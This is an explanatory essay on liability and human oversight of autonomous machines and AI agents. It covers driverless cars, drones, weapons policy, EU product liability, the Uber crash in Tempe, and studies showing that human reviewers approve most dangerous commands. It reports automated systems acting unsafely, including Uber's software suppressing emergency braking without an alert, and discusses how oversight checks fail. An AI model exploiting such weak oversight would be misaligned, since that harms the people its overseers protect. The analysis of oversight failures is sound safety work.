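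The Act therefore assigns the driver's responsibilities to others. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. When nobody aboard is responsible, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The regulator would take the matter up with the self-driving entity if a driverless taxi ran a red light, and with the operator if the taxi broke down in a tunnel and nobody dealt with it for an hour.

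When a car drives itself only part of the time, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is engaged. But that person must be fit to drive and must take over when the car gives proper warning.

The safety principles for these vehicles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Much of the detail depends on future regulations. In 2025, the government set a target of the second half of 2027 to implement the whole Act.

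US drone rules were originally written for drones with a human pilot. Part 107, which covers small commercial drones, requires a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in view unless the operator has an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. That requirement is workable for photographing a roof but not for inspecting 40 miles of power line.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, Part 108, in August 2025. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes the proposal as a move from pilot-centred compliance to authorising organisations, which would be responsible for safety management, maintenance and oversight. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be accountable for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who would oversee particular flights. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

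Under the FAA's proposed rule, unmanned aircraft could fly no higher than 400 feet and would have to take off from controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). They couldn't carry passengers (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

Moving responsibility to the organisation makes sense when the likely causes of a crash are poor maintenance, a bad route or an untested update, none of which a pilot on shift could fix. But a company can spread a decision across so many departments that nobody feels able to stop a flight. Having a named supervisor partly addresses this problem.

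Part 108 isn't law yet. The FAA sent its final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, but the text wasn't public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). So drone operators still need a waiver for most flights out of their sight, and the final rule may differ from the proposal.

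### Human judgment over weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each target. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

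The US government explained its reading of the phrase in a 2018 paper for a United Nations meeting. It said that what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander may exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. A ship's defences against incoming missiles show why the US wanted this flexibility, since a sailor who had to approve each shot might respond too late to stop a missile.

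The directive requires weapons to work within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions, and to stop or seek further instructions when they can't. According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and doesn't cover early research and experiments.

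American policy was changing during 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions, and future systems in which AI would initiate them while people monitor. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is a stronger promise than the directive makes, but the Pentagon could withdraw it more easily than it could withdraw a rule.

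On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. It also pointed out that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so a policy change could remove the person without any change to the weapon.

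Congress may write part of the wording into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the phrase harder for a defence secretary to delete, but it wouldn't settle how much judgment is appropriate.

### Claims against the deployer

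A deployer that follows safety rules has a stronger defence in court, but may still be liable. An injured person can sue for negligence. In English law, she must show that the deployer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. Most other legal systems have a similar claim based on fault. With a physical agent, the fault might be buying a machine unsuited to the site, ignoring a worn brake, or giving one supervisor more robots than he could watch.

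How much care is reasonable? In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, times the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when:

B < P × L

Suppose a warehouse receives 12 software updates a year, and testing the robots after each one costs €50, or €600 a year. Without tests, there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that a bad update causes an injury costing €300,000, which is an expected loss of €1,500 a year. If the tests would catch half of the bad updates, they would prevent €750 of that loss, more than they cost, so skipping them looks negligent. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, and English judges weigh the same considerations more loosely, but the example shows why "the supplier updates it automatically" is a poor defence.

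An employer can also be liable when it has done nothing wrong itself. If a forklift driver carelessly hits a visitor while working, the visitor can generally sue the driver's employer. English courts ask whether the driver's relationship with the company was employment or something like it, and whether the wrongful act was closely enough connected with the job.

This rule doesn't carry over to an AI agent that does the driver's job, because it depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong. An AI agent isn't a person in law and can't owe anyone a duty of care, so it can't commit a wrong for which the employer could answer. There is also no settled answer to how carefully a reasonable robot would drive.

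To address this, an expert group that advised the European Commission proposed in 2019 that a company using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable on the same terms as for the human. The group suggested judging the machine against human performance at first and, once machines outperform people, against comparable machines. This would stop a company from reducing its liability by replacing a careless driver with a robot that drives just as badly. But this is only a proposal, and for now the visitor has to show that a person or the company was at fault, or that the machine was defective.

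The older rule on employers' liability still matters because people work with the agent. If a technician ignores the company's test procedure and installs an update anyway, the company is usually liable for his carelessness, although the rule doesn't cover the robot's actions.

### Claims against the maker

Product liability doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), the victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products sold or first put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier ones.

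The directive expressly treats software as a product. According to Mondaq, makers remain liable for defects that arise from their updates or from missing security updates. Under the old rules, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence no longer covers a defect introduced by an update within the maker's control.

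Someone injured by a neural network could find it very difficult to prove their claim, so the directive lets a victim who presents a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect in some situations, such as when the maker withholds that evidence, the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

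Makers' best-known defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict it. The directive also covers only certain losses. An injured visitor can claim under it, but a company can't use it to recover the cost of a crushed pallet of its own stock.

### How a deployer becomes a maker

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer can take on the duties of a provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market. This happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In an example from *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm CMS, a recruiter who uses Microsoft's Copilot to polish the wording of CVs remains a deployer. If the recruitment team uses Copilot to build an agent that scores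 and ranks candidates, the company may become a provider. A waterworks might also become a provider by turning a general planning model into the safety control for its pumps.

The original supplier must then help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the product can fail, and access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it clearly stated that customers mustn't turn its product into a high-risk system. The waterworks should therefore check the licence for such a statement before it starts building.

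For most robots, the Machinery Regulation now defines when a modification is substantial. A physical or digital change is substantial if the maker didn't foresee or plan it and it makes the machine more dangerous, so that the machine needs either new protective devices with changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong. A company that makes such a change counts as the manufacturer and has to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and show that the modified machine complies.

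Adding a corridor to the robot's map in the way the manual describes would almost certainly not qualify. Replacing the model that decides how fast it may approach people might well qualify. Many cases in between are doubtful, such as a new prompt that lets the robot carry knives, so deployers should ask the maker in writing which changes it has planned for.

The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it into service, can be liable as a manufacturer. It has a defence if the injury came from a part that the modification didn't affect. For example, a warehouse that replaces a robot's navigation model doesn't become liable for an injury caused by a wheel that falls off because of a bad weld.

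### A visitor in the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse in the EU buys a delivery robot in February 2027. The robot's maker licenses a model from another company to recognise people in camera images. The robot can drive faster in aisles where the model detects nobody. A certified laser scanner makes the robot brake when anything appears within 1 metre.

In June, the maker sends out an update that installs a new version of the model and raises the top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres a second. The next morning, a visitor kneels to pick up her phone. The new model misclassifies her as a carton, and the robot approaches at full speed. The scanner detects her at 1 metre, but the robot hits her and breaks her wrist. Her losses come to €80,000.

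The scanner worked correctly. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At its old speed of 1 metre per second, it would have travelled 0.2 metres while reacting and 0.5 metres while braking, stopping 30 centimetres short of her. At its new speed of 1.5 metres per second, it needs about 1.43 metres to stop (0.3 to react and 1.13 to brake), so it hits her at about 0.9 metres per second.

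Her best claim is probably against the robot's maker under product liability. The maker controlled the update, so it can't argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The defence that nobody could have known about the defect looks hopeless, because anyone who recalculated the stopping distance would have found it. She has three years to start a claim, counted from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was liable. But she should ask for the records quickly, because the Machinery Regulation requires the data on the robot's safety decisions to be kept for only one year.

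The model's supplier can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the robot defective. In its defence, the supplier may cite a warning not to rely on the model for safety, such as the one Google DeepMind gives its customers. If the warning was clear, that defence is reasonable, and the robot's maker was probably at fault for letting the model relax a safety limit.

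The visitor would have to prove fault in a claim against the warehouse. The outcome would depend heavily on what an investigation found, including whether anyone had read the update notice, tested the robots before the morning shift, or kept visitors out of the aisles.

| Finding | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The maker raised the speed without enlarging the scanner's field | The maker |
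| The supplier had promised reliable detection of kneeling people | The maker and the supplier |
| The notice told sites to enlarge the field, and the warehouse ignored it | The warehouse for negligence, and perhaps the maker for allowing the higher speed before anyone had done so |
| A warehouse engineer had installed a different company's model | The warehouse, perhaps as a manufacturer |
| A technician had switched off the scanner to save time | The warehouse, for its employee's carelessness |
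| The visitor had climbed over a barrier | The same parties, but she might recover less or nothing |
| Nobody was careless, and she can't establish a defect | Possibly nobody |

If the maker and the warehouse both contributed to the harm, the warehouse's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the maker owes the visitor. The maker may have to pay the full €80,000 and then try to recover part of it from the warehouse. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the warehouse, that part would be €20,000, subject to national law and the contract between them. The warehouse should therefore settle in that contract who tests updates, who keeps the logs and who pays. Mondaq recommends that such contracts cover updates, access to logs, liability and insurance. The AI Act requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and the company that supplies its model, but that rule doesn't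 apply directly to machinery.

### Should deployers pay even without fault?

The case in the last row of the table is the strongest reason for strict liability, under which the deployer pays for injuries its machine causes even if the deployer took every reasonable precaution. Some countries already have rules close to this. In France, for example, the person in charge of an object can be liable for harm it causes without any proof of fault, so the visitor might win against a warehouse in Lyon but lose on the same facts in Munich. The EU hasn't removed this difference. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal.

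Supporters argue that the visitor never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from it, while the warehouse chose to run the robot and earns money from it. The warehouse is also easier to identify than a chain of software suppliers, and it can buy insurance.

Negligence law encourages a company to run a robot carefully but not to consider whether to run it at all, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a robot earns €2 an hour and, even with every reasonable precaution, causes injuries worth an average of €3 an hour while the building is open to visitors. If the company is liable only for carelessness, it can take those precautions, keep the robot running and pay nothing for the injuries. If it must pay for every injury, it loses €1 an hour during visiting hours, so it will run the robot at night instead.

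The main objection to making deployers strictly liable is that they may have little control over the danger. A corner shop that leases a robot can't inspect its neural network or refuse an update, while the maker can test the update once for thousands of customers. The shop would have to pay first and then try to recover the money from a much larger company. This is a good reason to make the maker strictly liable, as product liability largely does, but the objection is weaker when the harm comes from decisions the shop controls, such as letting the robot work among children.

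Strict liability could also discourage companies from using safer machines if it applies only to AI. Suppose forklifts with human drivers cause 10 injuries per million hours, 6 of them through carelessness, and robot forklifts cause 8. If a company must pay for every injury caused by a robot but only for those caused by careless drivers, it pays for 8 injuries with robots and 6 with human drivers. It would then pay less compensation by using the more dangerous forklifts. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the same rule to both kinds of forklift.

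It also isn't clear which machines strict liability should cover, since a robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless lorry are both AI agents that move. The 2019 expert group would have limited strict liability to technology that operates in non-private places and can typically cause significant harm. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal covered high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for deaths and injuries. A cap makes insurance easier to sell, but a young person who needs care for life could lose more than €2 million.

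Strict liability for deployers seems justified when heavy or fast machines operate among the public, provided that it also covers similar machines with human operators. It is harder to justify when the robot is light and can do little damage, or when the deployer had no real influence over the decision that caused the injury.

Britain's approach to self-driving cars is a practical compromise. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to identify the software fault, and the companies that hold the logs can dispute responsibility afterwards. The insurer can also recover money from an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. This rule would need some adjustment for warehouses, because in the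 example above installing the update caused the accident.

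## How well do human supervisors catch errors?

A supervisor can prevent an accident only by noticing the problem, understanding it and acting in time. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied how people run industrial plants, argued that automation can make all three harder. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to program and leave operators the rest, including emergencies that nobody could specify in advance. These emergencies demand more skill than usual, but operators have lost some of their skill because the machine now does the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

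Suppose a brewer ran every transfer by hand until her brewery bought an agent. Two years later, a valve sticks at night and the agent hands control back to her. Bainbridge explains that experienced operators reach a new setting in a few smooth actions, while people who are out of practice overcorrect, so the pressure swings above and below the target. The brewer can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her corrections. She also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but she doesn't have that time when an alarm goes off.

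The agent may even have masked the fault. If a cooling valve slowly clogs, the agent can open it a little wider each day. This keeps the temperature correct until the valve is fully open, and then the temperature rises with little warning.

People can lose a skill when they stop using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Before the software was introduced, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

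Vigilance decline is the gradual loss of attention when someone watches for a rare event. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine, can lead a supervisor to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

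If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more readings than an operator can, and faster, even an alert, well-trained operator can't verify the computer's decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last 6 seconds before the crash.

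| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
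| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

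Uber had added the one-second suppression to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The designers of the F-16's automatic recovery system had the same worry, but they delayed its action only until the last moment at which it would still work, whereas Uber's delay used up the time that was left. Uber's system was also designed not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision. By a rough calculation, braking at its maximum of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 to about 17 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

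The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In a later test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance that takes nearly 10 seconds to cover at 45 mph. The officer was driving at walking pace and knew what to look for, which made the pedestrian easier to spot. Even so, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least soften the impact.

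The agency named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had removed several safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

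Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and helped watch the road. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and that kind of experience can make watching seem unnecessary.

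### How long does a takeover take?

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the driver that its automated system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined results from 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had a device in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover. Individual drivers also differed more from one another in experiments with longer average times.

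A designer who allows only the average takeover time will leave many drivers with too little time. At 45 mph, a car covers about 55 metres in 2.7 seconds and 400 metres in 20 seconds. Takeover time also measures only how long the driver takes to first act. A driver who has just looked up may steer within 3 seconds without understanding the traffic well enough to steer the right way.

### Experiments with AI agents

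Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code writes and runs software, and it can ask the user to approve each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic measured how well 1,053 paid professional testers reviewed these requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

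The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the total blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. A supervisor who can see a colleague standing next to a machine may well be more careful than the testers were. But a deployer shouldn't assume that approval catches most mistakes. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the brewer catches half of them, a $15 review is worth its cost only when a mistake would lose more than $3,000. If the brewer catches only 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $11,000.

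People may notice failures much more readily when something makes them visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent and tracked their gaze, pulse and on-screen activity. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes code with a defect that passed every test. Participants readily identified the defect when a test failed, but often missed it when every test passed. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a defect, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that the supervision is working.

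*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work, so they need to supervise agents as they run. That would at least let them stop a harmful action before it happens. But when Anthropic's testers reviewed commands during the work, most of them still approved the dangerous one.

Evidence from physical settings is scarcer. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents to run three X-ray experiments. The person detected 12% of the errors that one group of agents introduced in each of the first two experiments, and 26% in the third. The agents also caught their own and one another's errors, so the rest did not necessarily go uncorrected. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical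 and scientific sense. This division of work is useful, but it relies on the agents to find most of their own team's mistakes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in everyday use, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

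That is plausible, but interruptions don't show how many errors people caught. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The findings also come mainly from software work, where users can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic used its model to estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, so a warehouse that copied these users' habits would be taking a larger risk.

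Much of the other research resembles factory work even less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, participants supervised a recording of an agent using websites, and they approved its actions by letting the video play. Using a recording keeps the conditions the same for everyone, but it can't show how someone would supervise a moving machine for eight hours.

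### Can oversight make things worse?

A requirement for human oversight can make an unsafe system seem acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The promise of a supervisor still reassures the public, lets an organisation use a system it could not otherwise justify, and gives the organisation someone to blame when something goes wrong.

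Some researchers call a supervisor in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the supervisor takes the blame and shields the company, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warn of the same danger when people delegate work to AI agents.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, since she had several seconds to act and spent them looking away from the road. But Uber had designed a system that depended on constant attention, and then removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that might have made up for a lapse.

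Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from badly designed supervision. They argue that people can supervise well if they have enough time to respond, information that the machine lacks, authority to stop it, and few enough cases to consider each one properly. Anthropic's data offer some support. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39% of the plans that it presents before starting work. A plan arrives at a natural pause, and the user knows what the work is meant to achieve. Some rejections are probably matters of taste, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch.

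The reply describes good oversight convincingly, but the deployer still has to show that the conditions hold. A warehouse can time how long its supervisors take to stop a forklift. It can also look up how often they have stopped one needlessly, and whether a manager reprimanded them for it. If the warehouse has never checked, it can't infer much about how safe its forklifts are from having a supervisor present.

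### Do the remedies work?

A deployer can measure how well a supervisor catches errors by adding proposals it knows to be bad to the supervisor's queue and counting how often the supervisor rejects them. These tests may also improve the supervisor's performance by making bad proposals less rare. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people searching images missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped them keep finding the rare ones afterwards. These were laboratory searches, but the task resembles looking through routine requests for a dangerous one.

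Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The deployer should therefore test supervisors with fake requests and never fake the machine's behaviour, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. The deployer also needs to run a fair number of tests, because a supervisor who catches 15 out of 20 fake requests has a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

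Giving supervisors a task doesn't reliably keep them attentive. A traditional method is to have operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". The safety driver in Tempe had a tablet for recording unusual events, but it didn't keep her watching the road. A task is more likely to help if it requires the supervisor to think about the hazard. For example, the brewer could trace the route of a transfer on a diagram before she sees the agent's proposal, although such tasks need testing too.

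There is better evidence for making errors visible. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught defects that caused a test to fail, so a deployer should turn as many silent errors as possible into obvious ones. A forklift could weigh each pallet and sound an alarm if the weight doesn't match the order. Such checks catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, so supervisors still have to look for the others.

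Limits on workload would probably help a little. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session, but even then they missed about 83%, so a shorter queue can't fix an approval step that people treat as a formality. Breaks also have to come early enough. Uber required one after four and a half hours of driving, but the crash happened 39 minutes after the car entered public roads. People who watch several machines at once have to divide their attention further.

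When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention as they drove and limited the cars to 25 mph. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own. The braking changes are probably the most dependable, because they still work when neither person is watching the road.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that isn't practical. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a flight simulator study of 16 airline pilots. After years of relying on automation, they could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map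 display. This suggests that plant operators' drills should include working out what has gone wrong, as well as turning the valves.

Drills also have limits, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

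The Google DeepMind researchers propose that agents occasionally give people tasks that the agents could do themselves. This is Bainbridge's idea of hands-on practice, with the software assigning the work. The Decoder describes it as a recommendation and reports no trial. It would be easy to try in a brewery. An agent that makes 2,000 transfers a year could leave 40 of them to the brewer. That should keep her used to running the pumps, but nearly all of the 40 would be routine, so she would still need a simulator to practise dealing with a stuck valve.

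## How can a few people supervise many machines?

People are poor at watching for rare failures, so some companies have their machines call for help when needed instead of asking people to watch them. One person can then serve many machines. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had 3,000 vehicles that February and about 70 people on duty worldwide to help them, or roughly one person for every 43 vehicles.

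A few people can supervise many machines by providing remote assistance, which means giving advice or approval from a distance while each machine controls its own motion. A remote assistant can answer a question and move on to another car. In remote driving, a person controls the car's motion directly, so each driver can handle only one car at a time.

### How a car asks for help

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's later statements describe roughly this sequence:

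1. The car sends a request, usually a question, such as which lane the cones close. It keeps using its sensors while it waits, and may work out the answer itself.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant who is certified for that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video.
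4. The assistant replies with a fact (the left lane is closed), a request to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, a suggested path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and then follows, delays or rejects it.

If the car still can't find a safe way forward, it stops, and a crew may have to come out and drive it away.

Much of the detail comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the advice that Aurora's driverless lorries receive to what a dispatcher tells a human driver. If nobody answers, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars typically stop, then send a plan for a person to approve or change.

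Waymo says in its letter that its cars wait "a matter of seconds" on average for an answer and settle most questions before anyone replies. The letter links to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

Assistants also help after accidents. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

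None of this helps a car that doesn't detect that it needs help, so a low rate of requests can mean either that the cars cope well or that they miss problems. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that one car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and that others had entered a closed construction zone. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and then issued a recall in the form of a software update.

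### Driving from a distance

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive a car remotely, and only after every other option has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though another part of Tesla's letter says it must be stationary. The software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

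A police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way in the confusion around a shooting, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo has a tool that lets a senior assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 6 metres at 45 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, and the remote driver still needs time to react. Tesla's speed limit keeps the distance short, but 1.3 metres is enough to hit someone standing close to the bumper.

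A quarter-second delay in receiving advice matters little when a car has stopped at roadworks. The greater risk is that the scene changes while the assistant is thinking, so the car has to check the advice again as it acts.

### What seven companies told a senator

| Company | One-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No | Texas and Pennsylvania |
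| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No | United States |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas and California |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No | United States |

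Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The other companies' assistants hold US licences, apart from a few at Motional who can't get one because of a disability.

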